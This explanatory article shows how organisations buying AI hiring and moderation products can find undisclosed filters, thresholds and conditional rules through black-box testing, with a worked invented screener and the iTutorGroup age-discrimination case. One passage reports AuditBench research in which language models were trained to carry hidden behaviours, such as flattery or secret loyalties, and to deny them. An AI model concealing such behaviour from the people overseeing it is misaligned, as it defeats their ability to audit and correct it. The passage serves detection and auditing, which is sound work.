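# Finding Undisclosed Rules in AI Products Bought from Vendors

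## What an undisclosed rule is and what a buyer can see

Organisations buy AI products to screen job applicants, decide on loans and moderate what people write. Such a product normally contains a learned model, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples, and a good deal of ordinary software around it. The ordinary software can contain explicit rules, such as rejecting anyone below a given score or blocking any message that contains a given word. The company that supplies the product (the vendor) controls the code and can look up these rules, but the organisation that uses the product on its own applicants or customers (the deployer) usually cannot.

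Kula, a recruiting product, is a convenient example because its makers document it in detail. Its AI scores each applicant's résumé against the job description, but other things can also end an application. According to Kula's *Auto-rejection rules and knockout questions*, a recruiter can have the software reject people based on their answers to the application form. If the recruiter sets the condition "less than 5" on a question about years of experience, someone who answers 3 is rejected without any human review. This happens on submission, according to *Reviewing new applications*, so a strong résumé doesn't prevent it. The recruiter can set a separate cut-off on the AI score; *Setting up AI screening criteria* gives 28 as an example. *Knockout questions* mentions that a fraud detector can also trigger automatic rejection.

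Nothing here is secret, because recruiters set the form rules and the cut-off, and Kula logs the name of the rule behind each form-rule rejection. A less open vendor could add another rule at the same point without recording it, and the deployer would see only a rejected applicant.

Two details in Kula's documentation matter to anyone testing this kind of product. The form rules run only on people who apply through the careers page, not on those a recruiter imports or adds by hand, so a buyer who tested Kula by importing a few hundred old résumés would not see the rules' effects. The fraud detector rejects people only on its first automatic run, so a recruiter who repeats the check by hand will not reproduce the rejection.

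### Filters, thresholds and conditional rules

An undisclosed rule is an explicit condition that fixes or overrides a product's output and that the vendor has not told the buyer about. For example, a line of code might reject every résumé under 200 words, regardless of the applicant's other strengths. That is an undisclosed rule unless the vendor has told the buyer about it, such as in the manual. A model that has learned to mark down short résumés has a tendency rather than a rule, because other strengths in the application can outweigh the short length.

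Rules come in three forms. A filter is a component that blocks or replaces an input or an output. A threshold is the value of an input or score at which the outcome changes, like the 28 above. A conditional rule applies only to certain inputs, and its trigger is the input or combination of inputs that activates it.

Dayforce, a personnel system that uses AI to give external job applicants a letter grade, has a disclosed conditional rule. When an applicant's city or ZIP code is in New York City, the recruiter sees a "Restricted" icon instead of the grade. Dayforce's *View Candidate Grades* attributes this to the city's legal requirements. An employer in Ohio who tested the product only on local résumés would never see the icon.

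The forms overlap in practice. Kula's five-year condition is a filter that contains a threshold. It is also a knockout rule, a type also used by lenders, which automatically rejects a case on a single criterion regardless of its other details. For a buyer, the forms differ in the trace they leave. A threshold shows up as a jump at one value, and a filter often shows up as a missing or standardised output. A conditional rule leaves no trace until someone happens to send the trigger.

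### Where a rule can sit

The most obvious place for a rule is a gate before the model, where Kula's form rules sit. A rule can also sit in a filter after the model. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models has filters in both places. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a system that runs the user's prompt and the model's reply through separate classification models. Microsoft lists "Medium" as the default severity threshold for categories such as violence and hate. Such a filter is partly learned, since a trained classifier rates the severity and only the cut-off is a rule. Google's filters for its Gemini models, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*, act as a barrier and do not directly influence the model's behaviour. Customers can adjust some of these filters but not others, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*.

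A rule can also be in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's message. For example, a vendor might write there that the assistant must never discuss refunds. That rule is explicit, but models do not always follow their instructions.

A model can also learn hidden behaviour in training. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained them not to admit to it. Some of the behaviours appear in many replies and others only in specific contexts. A user who met one of the context-specific behaviours would have trouble telling it from a conditional rule, even though nobody wrote a condition into any code.

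The fifth place is a customer setting, a criterion that the deployer has switched on or chosen.

If "hardcoded" means that a programmer wrote the condition and the code enforces it on every case, only the gate and the filter after the model clearly qualify. A customer setting comes close, since its code is fixed but its value can be changed. A system prompt has fixed wording, but the model doesn't reliably follow it. Learned behaviour is not hardcoded.

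A buyer probably should not care much about the distinction, because the applicant loses the job either way and the deployer has to explain why. Settings that employers chose themselves have done a lot of harm. Fuller, Raman and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Workers*, surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany and reported that most recruiting systems reject people who fail certain criteria, such as having no gap in full-time employment, whatever their other qualifications. Of the employers, 88% agreed that their process screened out qualified high-skills candidates because they did not match the exact criteria in the job description. Fuller told WorkingNation, a news outlet on employment, that almost half of US employers exclude anyone with a gap of more than six months.

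Deployers don't always know their own settings either. Kula has no single view of the rules for every job, and Kula says that copying a form does not always copy its rules correctly. Kula's *AI in application screening* warns staff not to tell customers who have set a rejection threshold that the product never takes automated action, even though it is described as "decision support."

### Levels of access

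Black-box access means being able to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more. A buyer with a trial account has this much. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish it from three other kinds:

- Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind an answer.
- White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training has set) and the ability to train it further.
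- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests. Help from the vendor's technical staff also belongs here.

White-box access to a model doesn't reveal explicit rules that run outside it, so it shouldn't automatically rank near the top for a buyer looking for such rules. For example, if the code that handles an application form applies an age limit before the model runs, that limit is not in the model's weights. A buyer with complete white-box access could study the network for a year without finding it, but might find it in an afternoon by reading the source code or asking a frank engineer.

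The term "white-box access" also has no settled definition. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, count source code as part of it. A contract that promises white-box access without defining it therefore leaves unclear whether the buyer will get source code, which this buyer wants most.

Few outsiders get inside access to AI systems. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that external researchers often rely on black-box interaction while internal teams may see everything, and that companies are disclosing less as competition grows. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access to source code, training data and internal evaluation results is highly limited, and developers decide whether third parties get any access at all. Both works are mainly about large general-purpose models. A mid-sized employer negotiating over a résumé screener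 has a different relationship with its vendor because it is a paying customer, but there is little reason to expect that it will see the code.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful scheme for a buyer. It separates access to the model from information about it and from the time an evaluator gets, then combines the three into levels, from black-box access with minimal information up to white-box access with comprehensive information. Those combinations may suit tests for dangerous capabilities, but a buyer of a finished product would do better to ask for black-box access with comprehensive information. A list of every filter, threshold and standing instruction would expose much less of the vendor's property than sharing the weights would, and it would cover every place described above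 except learned behaviour.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and several of their reasons apply to rules. An AI system has too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors choose the ones that seem relevant and can miss failures that typical test sets don't trigger. Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying the parts of a system separately. Their example is input and output filters. When a screener rejects a résumé, the buyer cannot tell whether the model rated it poorly or a filter dropped it. Finally, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without additional assumptions, so a buyer can find a rule by querying but cannot prove that there is none.

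The last point is correct, but a buyer can often supply the assumptions. An age rule, for instance, very likely has one or two cut-offs and depends on a date of birth or something close to it. If so, a modest series of queries will find it. The argument is much stronger for rules that depend on a combination of features that nobody thought to vary.

Some products also reduce the problem of inseparable parts by reporting when a filter blocks something. Google's *Safety settings* explains that the Gemini service returns an error code that distinguishes a safety block from other blocks, such as a blocklist match. Microsoft returns the category that triggered the block. Vendors choose whether to report this, and if a screener returned a low score instead of an error, the buyer would have no sign that a filter had acted.

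Cen and Alur ask what an auditor could learn without queries. They consider access to the training data, to the training procedure and to the model's "skeleton" (its architecture and the way its components connect). They argue that none of this material settles how the product on sale behaves, because the same data and procedure can yield many models that behave differently. Queries give evidence about that product, let an auditor try hypothetical cases before deployment, and do not require the vendor to open up its technology. Cen and Alur conclude that black-box access is the necessary minimum, but they do not claim that it always suffices. It gives no evidence of developers' intentions, and they cite Casper and colleagues on how deeper access can be more informative about what to fix.

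So the two papers are closer than their titles suggest, and their remaining disagreement is over how much documents are worth. Documents can reveal more about an explicit rule than about a model, because many different models may fit the same training data, while a line of code that rejects everyone without a driving licence allows only one behaviour. A gate would be visible even in Cen and Alur's own example of a skeleton, a hiring pipeline that sorts résumés by job category, scores them and applies a threshold. Their argument still holds in another respect, because vendors can hand over code that is incomplete or out of date, and only queries can check whether the running product matches what the vendor supplied.

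They also point out that an auditor who presumes compliance needs evidence to overturn that presumption, so the company gains by supplying little. If the auditor presumes noncompliance instead, the company has a reason to be forthcoming. A regulator may not be able to choose which presumption to use, but a buyer who has not yet signed can presume that there are undisclosed rules until the vendor shows otherwise.

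Experiments have since complicated both positions. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained well over a thousand small classifiers on synthetic data for each of two tasks and measured how well an automated auditor did with different resources. In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between two groups' average outcomes. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor's own model was reasonably large, while seeing the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. In the other task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input, and the auditor had to spot the swapped answers. When the auditor saw only yes/no outputs, it did no better than chance however many queries it had, scoring about 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. All but one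 of the levels of internal access clearly improved its score.

Although buyers mostly see only a yes or no, they are in a much better position to find a rule than the auditor in that experiment. They can send the same product one application after another and compare the answers. The auditor judged each answer by itself and had not learned how the particular classifier behaved.

Evidence is mixed on whether learned behaviour is easier to find with access to more than a model's outputs. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent try to identify the hidden behaviour in each of 56 models. With ordinary chat access, the correct behaviour was among its ten guesses in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool, in which a helper model writes varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internals did worse than this tool. But Goyal and colleagues cite an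 earlier auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective and a team with query access did not. The 58.0% figure also overstates a buyer's chances, because the tool bypasses the chat format, which a finished product rarely allows. Most of the tool's advantage came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded on those in more than 80% of runs, even after the more thorough of two kinds of training against confession. The gain was modest on models that had learned from example conversations, and it largely disappeared with the more thorough training.

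### Why the averages look normal

Buyers tend to ask vendors for overall accuracy and, increasingly, for average outcomes by group. A narrow rule can leave both almost untouched.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and an undisclosed rule rejects the 50 who live in one postal district. If the model would otherwise have passed 15 of them, the rule changes 15 outcomes and can change overall accuracy by at most 0.15 percentage points. Comparisons between groups are not much more sensitive. Suppose men and women would both pass at a rate of 30%, and a rule rejects none of the men and 2% of the women, who would otherwise have passed at that same rate. The women's rate falls to 29.4%, and the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often, is 0.98. More queries would make the estimate of this ratio more precise, but the ratio would still be close to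 1.

The problem is worse if the rule screens out applicants before the model runs, because they never receive a score and an accuracy figure based on scored applicants leaves them out.

Cen and Alur's notation shows what is going on. Write $f(x)$ for the product's decision on person $x$. A requirement on group averages has the form

$$|\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid G_1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid G_2]| \le \eta,$$

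where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the groups and $\eta$ is the gap that the auditor will tolerate. A worst-case requirement has the form

$$\max_{x \in S} \ell(f(x), x) \le \eta,$$

where $\ell$ measures how bad the decision is for a given input and $S$ is the set of inputs under scrutiny. The postal-district rule barely registers in the averages, but a single wrongly rejected applicant can break the worst-case requirement. The difficulty is that somebody has to find that applicant among all the possible ones.

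A third kind of requirement, that similar people receive similar treatment, helps a buyer decide what to test. Formally, $D(f(x), f(x')) \le L\,d(x, x')$, which means that the difference $D$ between two decisions may be no more than a fixed multiple $L$ of the difference $d$ between the two people. A rule that treats an applicant just inside the district very differently from an otherwise identical one across the street would violate this requirement. A buyer with only black-box access can look for such rules by running a paired test, which means sending the product two applications that are identical except for one feature.

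## A worked test of an invented résumé screener

The résumé screener in this section is invented, as are its three hidden rules and all the figures about its applicants. The reader knows the rules from the start, so can check each method against them.

Applicants upload a résumé and fill in a form, which asks for their date of birth, their sex, their longest gap between jobs in months and the answers to nine yes/no questions. A learned model rates the application, and the buyer sees only "advance" or "reject." Left alone, the model would advance 30% of applicants. Three rules override it:

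- The gap rule rejects everyone with an employment gap of more than six months, which is 15% of applicants.
- The age rule rejects women from the age of 52 and men from the age of 58, together 10% of applicants.
- The pair rule rejects everyone who holds a professional licence from another state and also asks for part-time hours. Of all applicants, 6% hold such a licence and 5% ask for part-time hours. The two are unrelated, so the rule catches 0.3%.

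The buyer has a trial account with black-box access and does not know about any of these rules. Cen and Alur note in *AI Auditing and the Access Question* that an auditor who tries every possible input on a deterministic system (one that always gives the same answer to the same input) learns exactly how it behaves. But even this short form allows about 3.3 million different applications, counting ages from 18 to 70 and gaps of up to 60 months, so the buyer has to choose which ones to send.

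### Random applications

A buyer with a few hundred old applications will probably want to start by running those. If a rule applies to a share $p$ of applicants, the chance that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen applications triggers it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

For a 95% chance of triggering the rule at least once, the gap rule needs 19 applications, the age rule needs 29, and the pair rule needs about 1,000. With 100 applications, the chance of triggering the pair rule is only 26%.

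A buyer can trigger a hidden rule without recognising it. Out of 1,000 random applications, the screener rejects about 770, and only about three of those combine the licence with the part-time request. The model would have rejected two of the three even without the rule. Suppose the buyer thinks to check this combination, one of 36 possible pairs of yes/no questions, and finds that all three applicants were rejected. Because the screener rejects 77% of all applicants, three ordinary applicants have a 46% chance of all being rejected. The buyer would need 12 applicants with this combination, all rejected, to bring the probability of such a result by chance below 5%, and finding 12 would take about 4,000 applications.

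However, the combination is rare only among real applicants. A buyer who writes the applications and decides each yes/no answer by tossing a coin will get it in about one application in four, so 11 applications are enough for a 95% chance of triggering the rule. Triggering the rule isn't enough to find it, because a rejected application could have failed for many other reasons.

### Paired tests from an application that passes

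To find the reason for a rejection, the buyer writes one strong application as a baseline. The applicant is a 38-year-old man with no employment gap and much more experience than the job requires, and he answers "no" to all nine questions. The screener advances the application.

The baseline application needs to pass by a clear margin. If it already failed, adding a long employment gap would not change the result. If it barely passed, a small learned penalty for some feature could cause a rejection that looks like a knockout rule. This screener shows no score, so the buyer checks the margin by removing three years of experience, and the application still advances.

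The buyer then tests 12 changes, one at a time: a "yes" to each of the nine questions, a change of sex, a gap of 60 months, and a date of birth that makes the applicant 70. The screener rejects the applicant with the gap and the 70-year-old, and advances the other ten.

Social scientists have long used this method on human employers. Cen and Alur cite an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who sent fictitious résumés in response to real job advertisements. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than identical ones with African-American-sounding names.

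Some of the buyer's results are misleading. The age rule treats women and men differently, but changing the sex made no difference because neither is near a cut-off at 38. The licence and the part-time request also did no harm separately. Changing one feature at a time from a single baseline shows only what that feature does when everything else stays the same, so a buyer should repeat the changes from several baselines, including an older woman.

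Age is also hard to change by itself. A 70-year-old who graduated 16 years ago is an odd applicant, but if the buyer also changes the graduation year to fit, the test changes two features at once. It is best to change the date of birth alone, then the graduation year alone, and then both, since a rule could depend on either.

Software can do some of this work. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) presents Aequitas, a program that searches for discriminatory inputs once the tester has listed the sensitive features. It is designed for learned models, but a buyer looking for the age rule would be asking much the same question.

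### Finding a cut-off by bisection

The buyer now knows that the screener rejects an applicant with a 60-month gap, but not where the threshold is. Testing every gap from 0 to 60 months would take 61 applications. Bisection takes far fewer if the outcome switches only once. The switch must then fall between two consecutive months, which leaves 60 possible places. Each test in the middle of the remaining range eliminates about half of them, so six queries are always enough because $2^6 = 64$.

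The buyer tries gaps of 30 months, then 15, then 7, and the screener rejects all three. It advances the applications with gaps of 3, 5 and 6 months, so the longest gap it accepts is six months.

The buyer can search for an age cut-off in the same way. There are 32 possible places for a cut-off between 38 and 70, so five queries are enough. For the man, the screener advances at 54, rejects at 62 and 58, and advances at 56 and 57. For a woman with the same résumé, the buyer first confirms a rejection at 70. The screener then rejects at 54, advances at 46 and 50, rejects at 52 and advances at 51. It therefore starts rejecting men at 58 and women at 52. A buyer who ran the search only for the man would have found an age rule but missed the six-year difference between the sexes.

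Bisection fails if the outcome switches more than once. Suppose the screener rejected only gaps of 7 to 24 months. Both ends of the range would pass, and the buyer would have no reason to look between them. A reasonable compromise is to test gaps in six-month steps, which takes 11 applications, and then bisect wherever two neighbouring results differ. This could still miss a rejected band narrower than six months.

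Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this kind of search to reconstruct complete decision trees. A decision tree sends each input through a series of questions until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf. Their algorithm starts with a random input and notes which leaf it reaches. For each numeric feature, it tries both ends of the range while holding the other features fixed, then repeatedly halves any interval whose ends reach different leaves. For each categorical feature, it tries every value. It then repeats the process from each new leaf.

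The researchers trained a decision tree with 26 leaves on German credit data, hosted it on BigML, an online prediction service, and attacked it from a second account. Their algorithm recovered every path through the tree in 1,722 queries, which took about 17 minutes. A variant that sent incomplete inputs, to see which question the tree stopped at, needed 1,150 queries.

The attack depended on BigML returning a confidence value with each prediction, because the two together almost identified the leaf. The search misses the split between two leaves that differ in one feature but return the same output. On another tree, which had 193 leaves but only 28 distinguishable outputs, the basic algorithm reached just a fraction of the leaves. The invented screener has only two outputs, so a buyer could not map it this way, but the buyer only needs to find the places where a good application starts to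 fail. If a product does return scores or confidence values, each one is worth recording.

### Testing combinations with covering arrays

No test so far has combined the licence with the part-time request. The nine yes/no questions and the gap (reduced to "none" or "12 months") make ten yes/no features, with $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. A covering array is a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two features, or any three, at least once. For ten yes/no features, the smallest possible array has six tests for all pairs and 12 for all triples, according to *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011).

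Their method for constructing the six tests is simple enough to do by hand. In test 1, every feature is "no." Each feature is "yes" in three of the other five tests, and no two features have the same three. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, one for each feature. Any two features are both "yes" in at least one test, because two sets of three tests chosen from five must overlap. Each feature is also "yes" in at least one test where the other is "no," which gives the two mixed combinations, and both are "no" in test 1.

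In the table, 1 means "yes." A is the gap, C is the out-of-state licence, G is the part-time request, and the other letters are the remaining questions.

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Result | Result with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | advance | advance |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject | advance |
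| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | reject | reject |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | reject | advance |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | advance | advance |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | advance | advance |

The buyer sends the six applications, all with the baseline's strong résumé, and the screener rejects tests 2, 3 and 4. All three have the 12-month gap, which the buyer already knows leads to rejection. Test 3 is the only one that combines C with G, so the buyer can't tell whether that combination also causes rejection.

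*Feedback Driven Adaptive Combinatorial Testing* (Dumlu, 2011) calls this a masking effect and warns that it leads testers to believe they have tested combinations that they have not. The remedy is to set the known trigger to its safe value and test again. When the buyer removes the gap from tests 2, 3 and 4, only test 3 still fails.

Test 3 now has five "yes" answers, and the buyer changes them back to "no" one at a time. The application advances when C or G changes, but not when B, H or I does. To confirm this, the buyer adds only those two answers, the licence and the part-time request, to the baseline, and the screener rejects the application. A buyer testing a chat product for banned word combinations needs to remove words one at a time in the same way.

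The buyer has found all three rules with 46 applications, including those used to check the baseline's margin. That number makes the method look better than it is, because every rule happened to depend on something the buyer had thought to vary. The same 46 applications would not have revealed a rule about email domains or file formats. The method also assumes that the screener treats test applications like real ones, and some products don't.

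### How many features should a test combine?

The usual guidance comes from ordinary software. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report that most failures depend on one or two input values and that progressively fewer depend on three or more. In a NASA database application, single values triggered 67% of failures, combinations of up to two triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. No failure in any of the software they examined needed more than six values. They also warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more.

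These figures describe accidental faults, and someone who writes a rule on purpose can add as many conditions as they like. Deliberate rules may still tend to be short, because people have to write and maintain them. But a rule with three conditions, such as one that rejects women over 52 who have no referral, is plausible. For features such as age and sex, combinations of three seem worth the extra tests.

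Covering arrays save more tests as the product gets larger. With $n$ features of $v$ values each, the number of tests needed to cover all combinations of $t$ features grows roughly as $v^t \log n$, so adding values increases the number of tests much more than adding features does. Ten features with four values each have over a million combinations. Kuhn and colleagues report that covering every triple takes 151 tests, compared with more than 900 if the tester generates them at random.

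Most buyers will use software to build the array. NIST's ACTS tool is free, and *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several others, including PICT. These tools often produce slightly larger arrays than necessary. For instance, the NIST guide's example for ten yes/no features covers all triples in 13 tests, one more than the minimum. ACTS also accepts constraints, which keep it from producing impossible applicants, such as someone with no degree and a degree from abroad.

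The buyer still has to pick a few values for each numeric feature, and bad choices can hide a rule. If the array had used a three-month gap for A, the gap rule would never have applied. It makes sense to run sweeps first and choose values on both sides of any cut-off they reveal.

Kuhn and colleagues also discuss the oracle problem, which is that a test result means little unless the tester knows what the right result would have been. Nobody can say whether a screener should advance a random applicant. But none of the ten features should disqualify a candidate as strong as the overqualified baseline, so any rejection is worth investigating.

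Covering arrays also work well with paired tests. In *A Combinatorial Approach to Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Models*, Patel, Chandrasekaran and colleagues build an array, then change one or more protected attributes, such as sex, in each of its tests. A buyer could send each of the six applications twice, once for a man of 55 and once for a woman of 55. In every test with neither the gap nor the forbidden pair, the screener would advance the man and reject the woman. *Coverage-Guided Fairness Testing* reports that earlier random tests for discrimination gave different results between runs, and that a combinatorial test set found more cases.

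### Noisy outputs and many comparisons

So far the screener has always given the same answer to the same application, but many products, especially those that use language models, sometimes give different answers. Suppose a new version of the screener advances the baseline only nine times out of ten. A single rejection after adding a gap would prove little, since this version rejects the baseline 10% of the time even without the gap.

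The buyer therefore has to repeat each paired test and can evaluate the results with a sign test. This test ignores the pairs in which both applications get the same result and looks only at the pairs whose results differ. If the feature has no effect, each of these changed pairs is equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. The probability that ten changed pairs all point in the same direction is

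$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 0.002.$$

The factor of 2 accounts for the possibility that all ten pointed the other way. If nine out of ten agree, the probability is about 0.02. If only eight agree, it is 0.11, which is weak evidence.

Spreading the repetitions over several different résumés is better than sending one pair ten times, because ten copies of the same pair only show that the effect is real for that applicant.

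A buyer who tests many features will also get false alarms. If 60 features have no effect and the buyer accepts any result below 0.05, about three will look significant by chance, and there is a 95% chance of at least one. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.0008 here. The buyer would then need 12 changed pairs in one direction instead of ten. For the 12 single changes in the worked example, the threshold would be about 0.004, and ten pairs would still be enough.

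Other corrections limit the proportion of false alarms among the findings (the false discovery rate) rather than the chance of any false alarm. They are less strict and probably suit a buyer who intends to check each finding anyway. Cen and Alur point out that reusing data from one audit in the next invalidates the usual guarantees, and that the problem is harder when the number of tests depends on earlier results. A search for rules nearly always works this way. The practical solution is to treat the first round's findings as suspected rules and test each one again with new applications, correcting only for the number of suspected rules.

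### Telling a rule from a learned preference

A sign test can show that a feature matters, but not why. The model might have learned to score résumés with gaps lower, without an undisclosed rule telling it to. Several clues help distinguish a learned pattern from a rule, though each has other possible explanations.

A rule makes the score drop suddenly at a cut-off, while a learned preference usually lowers it gradually. If the screener showed a score, a rule might give 81, 80 and 80 for gaps of four, five and six months and then 0 for seven. A preference would look more like 81, 78, 75 and 71. With only "advance" or "reject," both look like a sudden change, so the buyer has to find the cut-off for several applicants of different strength. If the model is weighing the gap against other qualities, a very strong applicant should be able to advance with a longer gap than a weaker one. Under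 the gap rule, the result changes between six and seven months for everyone.

Even a real step does not prove that someone wrote a rule, because some learned models produce steps too. A decision tree divides its inputs into separate regions. If gaps are recorded in whole months, a learned split at 6.5 months behaves the same as a written rule at six. Tramèr and colleagues found another source of steps in Amazon's prediction service, which by default sorted numeric inputs into bins before applying a smooth model. The output jumped at the edge of each bin, although nobody had written a rule.

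A better test is to keep the gap in the rejected application and improve everything else, with a better degree, more experience and a reference from the chief executive. If the application still fails, either the screener rejects every application with that gap, or it gives the gap more weight than any realistic qualification can offset. The buyer will find it hard to rule out the second possibility from outside.

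If ordinary applications get varying results when resubmitted, but those with a seven-month gap fail 20 times out of 20, something other than the noisy model is probably deciding. This comparison doesn't work on a deterministic product, because resubmitting any application gives the same result, with or without a rule.

A rule that acts before the model may also return a fixed message or an unusually fast reply, because the model never runs. If most replies take two seconds and replies to applications with long gaps take a fifth of a second, that strongly suggests such a rule. The buyer should change an irrelevant detail in each application, because the product may store its answers and reply quickly to an identical application. A slow, ordinary-looking rejection isn't evidence against a rule, because a filter after the model saves no time and a vendor can easily add a delay or vary the wording.

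None of these signs shows who chose the rule. Before blaming the vendor, the buyer should check whether the rule is a setting in its own account.

### Letting earlier answers choose the next query

Bisection is a simple form of adaptive testing, since each answer determines the next question. More elaborate adaptive methods test a whole product. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes one called BAFA, which measures how differently a product performs for two groups by estimating the difference between their AUCs. A group's AUC is the probability that the product ranks a random positive example from that group, such as a suitable applicant, above a random negative one, such as an unsuitable applicant.

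BAFA begins with a small, balanced sample of queries and trains two small language models to imitate the product's scores on them. One model makes the difference between the groups as large as the known scores allow, and the other makes it as small as possible. The true difference should lie between these two estimates. BAFA then queries the product on the inputs where the two models disagree most, since those scores will rule out the most possibilities. It repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

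Hartmann and colleagues first tried this on a hate-speech classifier that they had deliberately biased, using a pool of about 50,000 comments. BAFA needed 144 queries on average to reduce the error to 0.02, while stratified sampling, which draws at random within each group, needed 5,956. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1-mini inferred people's occupations from short biographies, and BAFA needed 340 queries compared with 1,748 for stratified sampling. The advantage was smaller when an error of 0.05 was acceptable, with BAFA needing 148 queries and stratified sampling 212 in the second experiment. For the first 100 to 120 queries of that experiment, BAFA was also less accurate than ordinary sampling, probably because the small imitation models differ so much from GPT-4.1-mini.

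BAFA requires scores, a known correct answer for every example and each person's group. The invented screener gives no scores, so the buyer could not use the method as published. More importantly, BAFA estimates differences between groups and does not recover rules. Hartmann and colleagues contrast it with red teaming, the deliberate search for failures, and say their goal is not to find the worst failure. A rule as narrow as the pair rule would barely change a difference between groups, just as the postal-district rule barely changed overall accuracy.

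## iTutorGroup and Workday: age limits in hiring software and who set them

The invented screener's age rule, with separate cut-offs for women and men, resembles one described in a real lawsuit. In May 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, sued three companies that sold online English lessons to students in China under the name iTutorGroup. According to the EEOC (2022), the companies programmed their application software in 2020 to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and the software rejected more than 200 qualified people in the United States. The rejections took place in March and April 2020, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note on the case, *EEOC Secures First Workplace Artificial Intelligence Settlement*.

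HR Dive, a trade news site, summarises the EEOC's account of how an applicant found the rule. The software rejected her immediately when she applied with her real date of birth. About a day later she sent the same information except for a later date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

iTutorGroup denied the allegations. It also argued that its tutors were independent contractors, whom the federal age discrimination law would not protect. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* shows that the two sides planned to gather evidence on the tutors' status first and on the software's rejections second. They settled before the second stage, so no court ruled on what the software did. Under the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023), a settlement that a judge approved,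 the companies admitted no wrongdoing. The EEOC (2023) announced that iTutorGroup would pay $365,000 to the rejected applicants, which comes to less than $1,825 each on average.

### What one pair of applications shows

If the two applications differed only in date of birth, they were a good paired test, and the later date led to an interview instead of a rejection.

But the two applications were sent a day apart, so a vacancy might have opened, or a person might have read the second one. The software might also have been erratic. If it had offered interviews at random with probability $p$, the chance of a rejection followed by an interview would have been $p(1-p)$, which is at most one in four. That is too high to rule out chance, but repeating the pair twice more with the same results would have cut it to at most one in 64. Sending the original application again would have been an easier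 check, because a second rejection after the interview offer would have made a new vacancy an unlikely explanation.

The two applications also reveal little about the rule itself. Suppose the applicant was 58 and gave a date of birth that made her 38. She would have learned only that a cut-off lay somewhere between those ages. She would have had no reason to think men faced a different one.

Settling both points would have taken few extra applications. If the alleged rule was real, bisection would have found the women's cut-off in four queries. The software would have accepted women of 48 and 53, rejected one of 55 and accepted one of 54. Changing the sex on the original application would then have shown that the rule differed by sex, because a man of 58 would have passed. A man of 70 would have failed, and four more queries between those ages would have put the men's cut-off at 60. Including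 a repeat of the original application, the total would have been 11 queries.

Changing just the applicant's sex worked only because her assumed age was between the two cut-offs. A 62-year-old would have been rejected as either a woman or a man, so it is safer to run the whole age search for each sex, as the buyer of the invented screener did.

Even the legal papers differ slightly on the rule. The EEOC's announcements put the cut-offs at "55 or older" for women and "60 or older" for men, while the decree describes an allegation that the company rejected women "over the age of 55" and men "over the age of 60." One application from a woman who had just turned 55 would probably have shown which version was right.

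If there had been a buyer, its tests would almost certainly have found the rule earlier. The form asked for a date of birth and age is an obvious feature to vary, so the first round of paired tests would have exposed the rule before the software rejected anyone. A buyer with a trial account can also submit as many invented applicants as it likes, without the risk a real applicant takes by sending a dozen false dates of birth.

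Average outcomes might not have revealed the age limits, because iTutorGroup hired thousands of US tutors a year and 200 rejections could easily have gone unnoticed in the total. Comparing applicants under and over 40, the age at which the federal law's protection starts, would have grouped the rejected people with everyone aged 40 to 54.

The EEOC accused iTutorGroup of programming the age rule into its own software, so somebody at the company presumably knew about it, and no vendor was hiding it from a buyer. The case is still useful to buyers because the applicant found the rule with only black-box access.

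### Was the software AI?

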